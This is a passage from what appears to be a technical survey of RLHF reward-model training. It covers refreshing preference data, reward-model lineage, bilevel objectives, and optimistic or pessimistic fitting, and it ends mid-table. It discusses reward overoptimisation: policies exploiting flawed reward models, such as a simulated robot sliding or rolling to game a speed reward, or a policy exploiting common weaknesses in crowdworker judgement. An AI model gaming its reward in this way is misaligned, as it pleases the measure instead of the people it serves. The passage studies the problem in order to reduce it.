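Hu and colleagues found that performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer. This seems to contradict the advice to include responses that the current policy rarely produces. But the buffer held the policy's past behaviour, and they point out that drawing from it finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. A developer worried that the policy has dropped a good response would have to look for that response specifically. The policy in Hu and colleagues' experiments also explored on its own because its learning algorithm rewards varied actions, and removing that reward hurt performance.

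Hu and colleagues note that on-policy algorithms don't have this problem because they collect fresh behaviour anyway. For language models, the closest equivalent is a reward model fitted to a public dataset of other models' responses. The dataset's comparisons may be accurate and numerous but still provide little information about the choices that the policy in training has to make.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

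The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues is the most systematic test of repeatedly collecting new preference judgements for language models. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the better one, and a reward model was trained on those labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps under a KL penalty so weak ($\beta = 0.0001$) that it did little to prevent overoptimisation. Most configurations had eight runs.

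The version that used only the newest comparisons best isolates the effect of collecting judgements on current outputs. Its fourth reward model was trained on no more comparisons than its first, and each policy restarted from the same reference policy. The difference between rounds was which policy had written the responses. The gold score fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth even at high divergence. This is a large difference, although the configuration had only four runs.

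Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Samples drawn from all rounds, no larger than the first dataset, did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, even though only about a quarter of the fourth-round sample was new. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample made little difference.

Fresh comparisons helped, but replacing most of them with older ones did no harm. This may be because each round restarted from the reference policy. During training, the policy would again produce the kinds of output that earlier policies produced, so the reward model would still need to be accurate on them. Old comparisons would be less useful if each round continued from the latest policy.

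Wolf and colleagues then tried combining the reward models instead of the data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did no better than using the latest one. Averaging their weights into a single network also made little difference, except at intermediate KL divergences. Averaging the scores worked considerably better with the larger reward models, as did training on the lowest score from any model. By the fourth round, both did nearly as well as pooling the data. Both take more compute, because every reward model has to score every response.

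The difficulty of recovering from early overoptimisation was clearest when training continued from the latest policy. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version that sampled old and new comparisons in the same way but restarted each time improved in every round, which suggests that the starting policy was the cause. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had left the policy with too little variety to learn from a better reward.

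They also tested a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous starting policy and the trained one. Performance improved steadily on average, and more with larger reward models, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover. A better reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy if the policy has already learned to exploit a worse reward model.

Gao and colleagues' calculation for repeated refitting also predicts shrinking gains, like those Wolf and colleagues saw after the third round. The second round would add 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues assumed that each round starts with the previous round's policy.

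Average scores can hide disagreement about the best responses, which matter most in training. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled both reward models' scores to the same mean and variance and compared the whole distributions. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round. This comparison can also miss disagreement, because two reward models could give a set of responses the same distribution of scores but rank them in opposite orders.

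### What a fixed judge cannot reveal

Wolf and colleagues' gold model gives a pair the same scores in the fourth round as in the first. Its scores aren't affected by fatigue, drifting standards or the policy outputs it has already scored, so two of the three premises hold by construction and the experiment tests only coverage. The gold model also can't have cyclic preferences.

In a small test on a simple task, training a simulated cheetah to run, Hu and colleagues replaced their scripted judge with two people, who gave 100 answers. The scripted judge measured only forward speed, so it rated a clip of the cheetah lying down and sliding slightly forward above one of it standing still. People would usually prefer the clip of it standing still. The robot trained on human answers moved more naturally, while the one trained on scripted answers sometimes rolled over. Asking about recent behaviour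 still helped when people gave the answers. However, the scripted judge answered every pair, while the people could skip those they found hard, so their recorded answers may look more decisive than their preferences were.

### Early rounds with human judges

The first large language-model projects to update their reward models did so because frozen ones had failed on good answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the first reward model is trained on the initial policy's outputs, which mostly deserve low rewards. As the policy improves, its answers become better than nearly all of these, and the reward model has had little training in distinguishing between answers that good.

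Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described Anthropic's version, which they called iterated online RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and compared their responses, and the next reward model was trained on the old and new comparisons together. Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and points in training, so that the comparisons covered a wider range of responses than the newest policy alone would have produced. According to Wolf and colleagues, each new policy restarted from the same initial model, which was later the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' own simulations.

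Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to earlier ones. Bai and colleagues warned that the newer model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, which could have affected the comparison. They therefore ran a controlled comparison, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the iterated data. This is stronger evidence than a gold model can provide about whether the method works despite ordinary human inconsistency. But crowdworkers made the judgements used for both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit a common weakness in their judgement would also have scored well.

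*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the cycle to agents that follow people's instructions. In 55,000 episodes of a single task, building a tower, people gave an agent varied instructions and marked how well it did. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks, used it to train a new agent, and added data from the new agent's deployment to the old data for a second round. They called this a proof of concept and left open how best to alternate training with human interaction.

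Meta routinely collected new preference data while developing Llama 2, its 2023 model. Lambert reports that it did so in 14 stages. Such reports show that experienced teams considered fresh comparisons worth paying for, but not how the models would have turned out without them.

### What developers report now

Lambert wrote in 2026 that the need for on-policy preference data is "not well documented" and that the evidence for it comes largely from technical reports describing several successful stages of RLHF. No open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. The balance between human and AI judgements for the latest commercial models is unknown.

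Developers also use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement learning researchers do. Lambert explains that, for preference data, it usually means the responses come from the current family of models, not from the exact policy about to be updated. The likelihood argument still holds in this case because it applies to pairs from any source. The risk is again to coverage, and it grows with the time between generating the responses and using the judgements.

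That time can be long. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data supplier runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and developers hope to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. They have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and if the training software isn't ready when the data arrive, the comparisons become outdated. A team may therefore have to refit its reward model on the suppliers' schedule, even when a different schedule would be statistically better.

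Automated feedback arrives much faster than human judgements. *CAFE* (2026) trains a search agent and a critic that share one 7-billion-parameter model. Each cycle has 100 steps of reinforcement learning, followed by an update on preference pairs mined from the agent's own attempts, eight for each prompt. Five cycles take about two days on eight processors, or less than ten hours each. If human judgements arrived weekly, the agent would go through about 17 cycles between batches. *CAFE* keeps its preference pairs close to the current policy by doing without human judgements, which were the slowest part of the older method but also connected the reward to people.

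### Reward models that share the policy's origins

Many developers download a reward model trained by someone else instead of collecting new judgements, often choosing one with a high benchmark score. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the popular RewardBench test correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder test and identified a possible reason: the best reward model depends on which policy it will train.

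They took one starting policy, the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, and trained it by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy, without further training. The table leaves out three reward models that scored very poorly on the benchmark, including some deliberately trained on reversed labels.

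| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, comparisons include Tulu's own mix | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, comparisons from another mix only | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy in training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

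Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The lineage has to be close. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both built on the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ in their later training, but sharing that base was not enough in this experiment.

The two uses may differ because PPO takes responses much further from what the starting policy would write. Picking the best of 16 keeps them close, and the Llama-based models ranked those responses well. PPO leads to responses that no reward model was trained on, and a reward model that started from weights similar to the policy's may extrapolate to them better. This explanation fits the results, but Malik and colleagues did not test it, and only three of the reward models came from Llama Instruct.

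Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, cites it as evidence that on-policy data is particularly important for RLHF. The table's first two rows are the relevant comparison because all of their reward models come from the Tulu family. Tulu's own mix includes responses from the starting policy, and reward models trained on it gave results one to four points better after PPO. But that mix also has 270,000 comparisons against 80,000 in the other, and its prompts match those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute the other mix's lower results to the mismatch in prompts. The experiment supports using data suited to the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy's own responses made the difference. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the pairs in Tulu's mix.

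They advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model. However, shared origins may have a drawback. In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight models, reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

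An equal bonus for everything the policy writes would not affect training, but the bonus might be larger for responses more typical of the base model. The policy would then learn to write more of those responses whether or not the judge prefers them. Malik and colleagues compared the outputs of different models, so their test doesn't measure how the bonus varies among one policy's responses.

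## Policy performance inside the reward model's training objective

New comparisons change a reward model's training data but not its loss, so the best reward is still the one that most accurately predicts the judge's choices. Some researchers also change the loss by adding a term that depends on the policy, such as how its outputs would shift if the reward changed, or how much reward it could earn. Improving that term can make the reward model less accurate at predicting the judge's choices, so the learned reward may no longer be an estimate of what the judge prefers.

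### Fitting the reward and its policy together

Iterated RLHF treats the comparisons as given whenever it refits the reward model. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object that the comparisons come from a policy trained on the reward, so a different reward would have produced different comparisons. They write RLHF as a bilevel problem, which means one optimisation problem nested inside another. The outer problem chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$, and the inner problem trains a policy $\pi_\phi$ on the resulting reward. For a single prompt, the outer problem is

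$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\log P_\phi(c \mid y, y')$$

where $c$ is the judge's choice and $P_\phi(c \mid y,y')$ is the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. This is the ordinary comparison loss with its sign reversed, except that the policy supplying the pairs now depends on $\phi$. In the terms of performative prediction, ordinary refitting looks for a stable reward model, and bilevel training looks for an optimal one.

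Because $\phi$ appears in two places, the product rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log P_\phi(c)\big]}_{\text{fitting term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(c)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\phi(y) + \nabla \log \pi_\phi(y')\big)\big]}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The fitting term is the usual gradient, which changes the reward to predict the existing choices better. The steering term changes the reward so that the policy produces pairs whose choices are easier to predict. The judge's choice probabilities add nothing to the steering term, because they depend on the pair and not on $\phi$.

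With a KL penalty, the exact formula for the optimal policy makes the steering term easier to read. The log of the policy's probability is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r_\phi/\beta - \log Z$, so

$$\nabla \log \pi_\phi(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r_\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'' \sim \pi_\phi} \nabla r_\phi(y'')\Big)$$

Substituting this into the steering term shows that the term raises the rewards of both responses in a pair, the loser's as well as the winner's, if the reward model predicted the judge's choice better than average, and lowers both if it predicted the choice worse than average.

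### The case for the steering term

Chakraborty and colleagues say that leaving out the steering term gives "an incorrect objective" for the reward, and they blame this for the gap between existing methods and agents trained on the true reward. Their framework also covers problems outside RLHF, where the argument is convincing. For example, a designer chooses where to put a workbench so that a robot arm uses as little energy as possible. The arm moves differently for each position, so a designer who assumed its movements would stay the same could choose badly. In another example, a government sets tax rates to maximise social welfare, and households respond by working and spending differently.

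The steering term can also stabilise training. In the earlier example, where the reward model could only give a bonus for length, refitting it at $\beta = 0.1$ on the newest comparisons never converged. The bilevel objective for the same problem has a maximum at about 540 words, and small gradient steps could converge there, close to the 560 words that the true reward would produce.

Those designers want to improve energy use and social welfare, but the preference version replaces these with the log-probability of the judge's choices. This measures how predictable the choices are, and the winner can be very predictable even when both responses are terrible.

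### What happens when some comparisons are easier

Suppose a chatbot can answer programming questions with code or with an explanation. When the judge compares two code answers, usually one works and the other doesn't, so the choices split 95/5. Choosing between two explanations is mostly a matter of taste, so those choices split 55/45. Even a reward model that predicts these probabilities exactly has an average loss of 0.199 on the code pairs and 0.688 on the explanation pairs.

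If the judge only compared code with code and explanations with explanations, its choices would contain no evidence about which kind is better. The fitting term would therefore not constrain the reward gap between the two kinds, and the steering term would keep raising the reward for code because more code means a lower average loss.

Mixed pairs provide the missing evidence, but they may not be enough. Suppose the judge prefers the explanation in 73% of them, so the correct reward for code is 1 lower than for an explanation. The table assumes that the reference policy uses each kind half the time, that $\beta = 1$, and that the reward model perfectly predicts pairs whose responses are both the same kind. For simplicity, it also treats all mixed pairs as alike.

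| Reward of code minus reward of explanation | Share of code answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 27% | 0.611 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.568 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.497 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.296 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.202 |

The correct reward has the highest loss in the table. A reward of 8 in the wrong direction has almost the lowest loss possible, even though the policy trained on it nearly always gives the kind of answer the judge likes less. As the error grows, the loss on each mixed pair rises steadily, but the share of mixed pairs falls exponentially. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the table already assumes an unlimited number.

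Gradient training might not get that far, because the loss has a shallow local minimum just above a gap of zero. If training stopped there, the policy would still choose code more than half the time. A smaller $\beta$ makes the steering term push harder toward a higher reward for code. When the two kinds have equal rewards, the fitting term lowers the relative reward of code with a gradient of about 0.12. The steering term raises it with a gradient of about the same size when $\beta = 1$, and about 1.2 when $\beta = 0.1$.

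If the judge had preferred code, the steering term would still have pushed in the same direction, exaggerating a correct preference. Its direction depends on how decisively the judge chooses within each kind, not on which kind is better. The same effect occurred in the earlier example of performative optimality, where understating the gap between good and bad answers lowered the loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't discuss this possibility in presenting their preference objective. Their general framework allows a penalty on the reward's parameters, which could keep the rewards from growing without limit, but the preference objective omits it. Even if included, the penalty would apply to large rewards whether they were correct or mistaken.

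A partial repair is to count only the loss above what a perfect predictor would have. That difference can't be negative, and the true reward brings it to zero under any policy, so making the comparisons easier no longer helps. Two independent judgements of each pair are enough to estimate a version of it. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, $q$ the predicted probability, and $p$ the true one. Then

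$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_1 - q)(c_2 - q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The repair requires twice as many judgements, and a badly wrong reward can still have almost no excess loss if its policy avoids the pairs that would reveal its errors. Training can therefore favor errors that persist because the policy avoids those pairs.

### Computing the steering term

The steering term requires the developer to know how a fully trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues get this from the fact that at the policy's optimum, the gradient of its expected reward $V$ with respect to its parameters $\theta$ is zero. The optimum must move with $\phi$ to keep the gradient at zero, which gives

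$$\nabla_\phi\, \theta^*(\phi) = -\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} V\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta} V\big)^{-1}$$

The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have $10^{18}$ entries. The algorithm therefore trains the policy for a limited number of steps instead of to the optimum, and the experiments use first-order approximations of the gradient, which take less compute.

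The average squared gradient of the outer objective provably shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds, assuming that the inner problem has a single optimum and that the algorithm has exact gradients and second derivatives. This guarantees that the procedure approaches a point where the objective stops improving, but not that the reward there is accurate. The shallow dip in the programming example would satisfy the theorem.

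In simulations of a walking robot and of a robot arm that opened a door or pressed a button, the method reportedly needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods and performed almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The main comparison was with PEBBLE, which relabels its replay buffer, using the same hyperparameters. Each curve averages five runs, and a scripted teacher made the judgements, with some deliberate mistakes. Every policy was scored on the true reward, so the results show better behaviour, not merely more predictable choices. The experiments used approximations of the steering term, so it is unclear whether the exact term would do as well. These tasks may also have had no group of bad behaviours that was unusually easy to judge.

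Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) warn in *SAIL*, which shares five authors with *PARL*, that such approximations "can be arbitrarily bad". Their method avoids the inverse matrix by using DPO's implied reward, which turns the bilevel problem into a single-level one. Let $F_\theta$ be the log-probability that this reward gives to the judge's choice. The fitting term is the average of $\nabla F_\theta$, as in DPO. The steering term is the average of $F_\theta\,(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^w) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^l))$, which needs only quantities that a language model can already compute.

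The steering term encourages diversity only in the implied reward, which limits the interpretation that it encourages exploration because the two responses should be "as diverse as possible". If the policy's implied reward is 3 higher for the winner than for the loser, $F_\theta$ is about −0.05, and if the two implied rewards are equal, $F_\theta$ is about −0.69. The steering term therefore favours pairs with one clearly better response and one clearly worse one, and it makes both more likely. Two good answers that take different approaches but have similar implied rewards count as a poor pair. The DPO term lowers the loser's probability, so the overall effect on the loser depends on how the two terms are weighted.

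One version of SAIL adds only the steering term and takes its labels from a separate reward model. On a dataset of general questions, a GPT-4 judge compared each policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. With Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 47.2% for SAIL and 39.1% for DPO. With the smaller Phi-3, it was 42.3% for SAIL and 34.2% for DPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 conversations, rose from 8.05 to 8.61 for Llama but fell from 8.44 to 8.37 for Phi-3.

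The steering term may not have caused these gains. This version of SAIL also trained on fresh responses from the current policy, labeled by a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, and the DPO baseline had neither. Iterative DPO would have been a fairer comparison, but Ding and colleagues left it out because of the compute it required. In their tests on a half-billion-parameter model, this version of SAIL already took nearly three times as long as DPO.

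If the bilevel objective were the right one, the added gradient (the steering term) should get full weight, but this version worked best with a weight of 0.3. In another version, which combined the steering term with a self-labelling term, weights above 0.4 could make training unstable. Noise in the estimated gradient or a flaw in the objective might explain this.

More recent work has made the steering term easier to compute and more general. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) adds an entropy bonus to the inner problem, which gives the optimal policy an exponential form like that of the KL-penalised one. It then replaces the inverse matrix with a quantity that an agent can learn the way it learns a value function, except that the quantity sums the gradient of the reward over future steps instead of the reward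 itself. If the policy network can't represent the exponential form exactly, the gradient computed this way has an error that grows with the mismatch.

To reach an error of $\epsilon$, their method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, whereas the best earlier method they list needs $1/\epsilon^3$. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000. (The printed gradient formula has the opposite sign from the loss they define, apparently by mistake.) But the preference objective still measures how predictable the judge's choices are under the policy that the reward produces, so a more efficient algorithm would reach the mistaken reward in the programming example sooner.

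### Predicting the labels with the value function

Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), put a different property of the policy into the loss. They ask how well the robot's value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, its estimate of discounted future reward, predicts the judge's choices. For two clips $A$ and $B$, the prediction uses only the first state and action of each:

$$P_\theta(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(Q_\theta(s^A_0, a^A_0) - Q_\theta(s^B_0, a^B_0)\big)$$

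The cross-entropy between these predictions and the judge's choices is the outer loss, $L_{\text{outer}}$. The reward model doesn't appear in it directly, so the algorithm links the two through a trial update:

1. It copies the value function and trains the copy for one step on states and actions from the replay buffer, using the current rewards. With learning rate $\eta$, the copy's parameters become $\hat\theta = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta J_Q(\theta,\phi)$, where $J_Q$ is the usual squared error between a value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
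2. It uses the copy to predict the judge's choices and calculates $L_{\text{outer}}(\hat\theta)$.
3. It traces the loss back through the trial update to the reward model and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce it.
4. It trains the real value function and the policy on the adjusted rewards.

By the chain rule, each state and action in the batch contributes the following to the reward model's gradient:

$$h(s,a)\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(s,a), \qquad h(s,a) = 2\eta\,\nabla_{\hat\theta} L_{\text{outer}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

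If a higher value at $(s,a)$ would improve the predicted choices, $h$ is negative and the reward there goes up. The outer loss adjusts rewards all over the replay buffer, including at states that never appeared in a comparison, so a few labels can have a wide effect. The ordinary loss compares total rewards within the clips that the judge saw, and it affects the rest of the robot's behaviour only through the reward network's generalisation.

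Liu and colleagues added this step to PEBBLE, so comparing the result with PEBBLE alone isolates the step's effect fairly well. A scripted teacher gave 100 judgements for the easiest tasks, such as walking or pressing a button, and up to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Across ten runs per task, they report large improvements over PEBBLE and over SURF, which adds artificial labels and data augmentation. They then varied the number of judgements from 100 to 2,000 on walking and door opening. The advantage was clear with few judgements and shrank as the number grew.

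They also argue that the method learns a more accurate value function, but the evidence for that is weaker. The mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.10 for walking and from 0.52 to 0.48 for door opening. Across ten runs, each difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Why a correct value function can contradict a correct label

The outer loss uses the value at the start of a clip as a measure of the clip's quality. But the judge compares what happens in the clip, while the value function adds up rewards until the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward in an endless task, about 60% of the value at the start of a 50-step clip comes from after the clip ends.

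Suppose a judge compares two 50-step clips of a robot. In one, the robot runs and earns a true reward of 1 per step, but it falls just after the clip ends and earns nothing more. In the other, it walks, earns 0.8 per step and never falls. The running clip earns 50 in total and the walking clip 40, so the judge correctly prefers the running clip. An accurate value function gives 39.5 to the start of the running clip and 80 to the start of the walking clip, so it predicts the opposite choice with near certainty. The outer loss on this comparison is about 40, even though the rewards, the values and the judge's choice are all correct. Reducing the loss would mean making the rewards wrong, for example by rewarding the robot for lying on the ground.

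The value function also depends on the policy. It assumes that the current policy chooses every action after the first, but the clip may show the actions of a much earlier policy. If two clips start from the same state with the same action, they have equal values no matter how differently they continue, so the predicted choice between them is always 50/50. When the policy changes, the predictions for old comparisons also change, even without new judgements. The fitted reward can therefore depend on the policy even when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model can represent the true reward. Under those conditions, an ordinary fit would not depend on the policy.

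Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary comparison loss alongside the outer loss. They say the comparison loss is needed to keep the reward consistent with human preferences, and that neither loss can be removed. The comparison loss fits the reward to the judge's comparisons, while the outer loss works more like a guess about the states that no judgement covers.

Such a guess is most useful when judgements are scarce, which is consistent with the shrinking advantage in their experiments. When judgements are plentiful, the outer loss can only pull the reward away from the judge's preferences or leave it unchanged. A developer could reduce the weight of the outer loss as judgements accumulate, so that the fit approaches the ordinary estimate. Their theorem that the gradient of the outer loss goes to zero doesn't establish whether this reduction is needed, because it doesn't cover the accuracy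 of the reward at that point.

### Adding a bonus for achievable reward

Reward-biased estimation, Kumar and Becker's 1982 remedy for controllers stuck on pessimistic models, also changes the loss, but it does so to compensate for missing data. In preference learning, let $J^\star(r)$ be the highest value of expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy could achieve if $r$ were the true reward. From the formula for the optimal policy, this is $\beta \log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. With $n$ comparisons and a weight $\alpha > 0$, the two versions of the fit are

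$$\hat r_{\text{optimistic}} = \arg\min_r\,\big[\,n L(r) - \alpha J^\star(r)\,\big], \qquad \hat r_{\text{pessimistic}} = \arg\min_r\,\big[\,n L(r) + \alpha J^\star(r)\,\big]$$

Where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain, optimistic fitting favors a reward under which the best policy would score very well, while pessimistic fitting favors one under which it would score less well. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies both to language models, using optimism for online training and pessimism for fixed datasets.

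Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the optimistic fit could raise $J^\star$ without limit just by adding a constant to every reward. The usual solution is to require that the average reward be zero under a fixed policy, called the calibration policy.

### Optimism when more judgements will come

Optimism can help in cases like the chatbot that guessed instead of asking clarifying questions. The true reward for asking was 1 higher than for guessing, but asking lost three of four comparisons, so the ordinary fit scored it 1.10 lower. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then asked only about twice in 100,000 responses.

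Suppose the calibration policy always guesses, which sets the reward of guessing to zero. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the optimistic fit gives asking a reward 1.95 higher than guessing, so the new policy almost always asks. This fit predicts the four comparisons less accurately, but four comparisons are weak evidence, so the increase in achievable reward outweighs the loss of accuracy.

The developer can now test the optimistic estimate by comparing each of the new policy's responses with one from the old policy. In 1,000 such pairs, the judge would choose the clarifying question about 731 times, and the fitted gap would fall to 1.00. If asking had been worse, the developer would also have learned that from these pairs.

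The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose with so little data. In this example, the fit stays at the pessimistic estimate if $\alpha$ is below 2, and the reward for asking has no upper limit if $\alpha$ is 3 or more. $\alpha$ also has to become small relative to the number of comparisons, $n$. With $\alpha$ still at 2.5, the 1,000 new comparisons make the bias negligible. If the developer instead increased $\alpha$ in proportion to $n$, say to $0.1n$, the fitted gap would converge to 1.59 instead of 1, and more judgements would never correct it.

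Letting the weight fall to zero would remove the protection against getting stuck, so Kumar and Becker made the weight grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations. While the policy avoids an underrated response, the evidence against that response stays fixed, so a growing bonus eventually outweighs it and the policy tries the response again. If $\alpha = \sqrt{n}$, the weight reaches 100 after 10,000 comparisons, which is only 0.01 per comparison. If every comparison tested the same gap, the fitted gap would be 1.05.

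This argument assumes that the developer can find the reward with the best overall score, but gradient training may fail to find it. The derivative of $J^\star$ with respect to a response's reward is the response's current probability minus its probability under the calibration policy. For the clarifying question, the derivative is about 0.00002 at the starting reward of −1.10, so there is almost no slope towards the optimistic solution at 1.95, even though that solution scores better. The bonus is therefore weakest for responses that the policy has stopped producing.

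The choice of calibration policy can also undo the optimism. If the calibration policy guessed half the time and asked half the time, $J^\star$ would depend only on the size of the gap between the two, not its direction. A lead for guessing would earn the same bonus as an equal lead for asking, and the bonus would make the original error worse.

### Pessimism when the dataset is fixed

A developer who can't collect more judgements can't test an optimistic estimate, so the earlier result that a deliberately pessimistic reward can be better to train on applies here. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) showed this for linear rewards in *Principled Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback From Pairwise Or k-wise Comparisons*, even though the ordinary estimate in that case converges to the truth as data accumulate. Policy training searches for the highest reward, and among many poorly tested responses,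 the highest estimate is often too high by chance.

Suppose a rare kind of answer has a true reward 1 lower than the usual kind, but it won three of the four comparisons in which it appeared. The ordinary fit estimates its reward as 1.10 higher than the usual kind's, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy produces it almost every time. The pessimistic fit, with $\alpha = 2.5$ and the usual kind's reward set to zero, lowers the estimate to −0.03, and the policy produces the rare kind 41% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, the share falls to 12%.

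If the rare kind had won 3,000 of 4,000 comparisons, a weight of 2.5 would have moved its reward by less than 0.01. The penalty therefore most affects high rewards based on little evidence, and the developer does not have to calculate how uncertain each reward is. The penalty needs to shrink relative to the data for the same reason as the optimistic bonus. If it grew in proportion to $n$, it would keep lowering the rewards of good responses that the judge had approved thousands of times.

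The pessimistic fit becomes simple when one network represents both the reward and the policy. If the average reward under the calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is zero, the DPO formula gives

$$J^\star = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The reference policy is fixed, so adding $\alpha J^\star$ to the loss amounts to training the policy to imitate the calibration responses. When these are the preferred responses in the dataset, the result is DPO plus supervised fine-tuning. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Zhihan Liu et al., 2024) derives this combination, which keeps the policy near responses that a judge has seen and liked.

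The optimistic version has the opposite sign, so it trains the policy to make the calibration responses less likely. The formula doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead. Some may be clarifying questions and others worse answers, and only new judgements can distinguish the two. Optimism with a fixed dataset would therefore make overoptimisation worse.

If a pessimistic policy also supplies the next comparisons, self-reinforcing errors become more likely. A developer could instead collect comparisons with an optimistic policy and give users a pessimistic one, fitting both to the same judgements. Another option is to leave the reward model's loss unchanged and explore by choosing which pairs the judge compares, as Asghari and colleagues did when they selected informative comparisons. The fitted reward then remains an ordinary estimate of the judge's preferences.

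## Labels and features supplied by the models themselves

A policy can write millions of responses, but a judge will read only a small fraction of them. The unread responses are easy to produce, and they are the kind that the reward model needs to score accurately. Several methods therefore update the reward model on responses that nobody has judged. They take the missing preference labels from the reward model or the policy, or they give the reward model the policy's internal computations as extra inputs.

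### Why a model's own labels carry no new evidence

Suppose a label $\ell$ states which of two responses is better, and a program computed it from the two texts and a set of existing models $M$. For an ideal statistician who already has the judge's past comparisons and the models,

$$P(r \mid \text{comparisons},\, M,\, \ell) = P(r \mid \text{comparisons},\, M)$$

Someone estimating the judge's reward $r$ learns nothing about it from a label $\ell$ that she could have computed herself. When people judge the policy's outputs, the policy's probabilities drop out of the likelihood, but the judge's answer stays in. A computed label drops out too, so even a million of them would leave her estimate unchanged. Unlabeled responses don't help either, because they show what the policy does, not what the judge thinks of it.

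The argument leaves real reward models some room to improve because they fall short of an ideal statistician. A pretrained language model was trained on a vast number of reviews, corrections and arguments about what makes an answer good. A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons may have used little of that knowledge, and labels from the language model can pass some of it on. Unlabelled responses can help a network represent unfamiliar kinds of text, and an extra training term can discourage erratic scores. In the same way, someone can find a mistake in her own proof by rereading it, without learning any new facts.

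All of these methods make better use of existing evidence. If the judge dislikes something that every model in $M$ rates highly, and neither the comparisons nor the pretraining text contains any evidence of that dislike, relabelling will not reveal it.

### How self-labelling widens every gap

In the simplest form of self-labelling, the reward model scores two responses and is then trained to prefer the one it scored higher. If it scores the first response higher by $g$, its loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. The slope of this loss, $-\sigma(-g)$, is negative for every $g$, so training always increases the gap, whether or not the order is right.

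Suppose the judge prefers the second response 70% of the time. The correct gap is $\log(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.85. The reward model's gap is +0.2, which slightly favors the first response. Each step in the table changes the gap directly by the size of the slope.

| Steps | Gap | Predicted chance that the second response wins | Loss on the model's own label | Average loss on the judge's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
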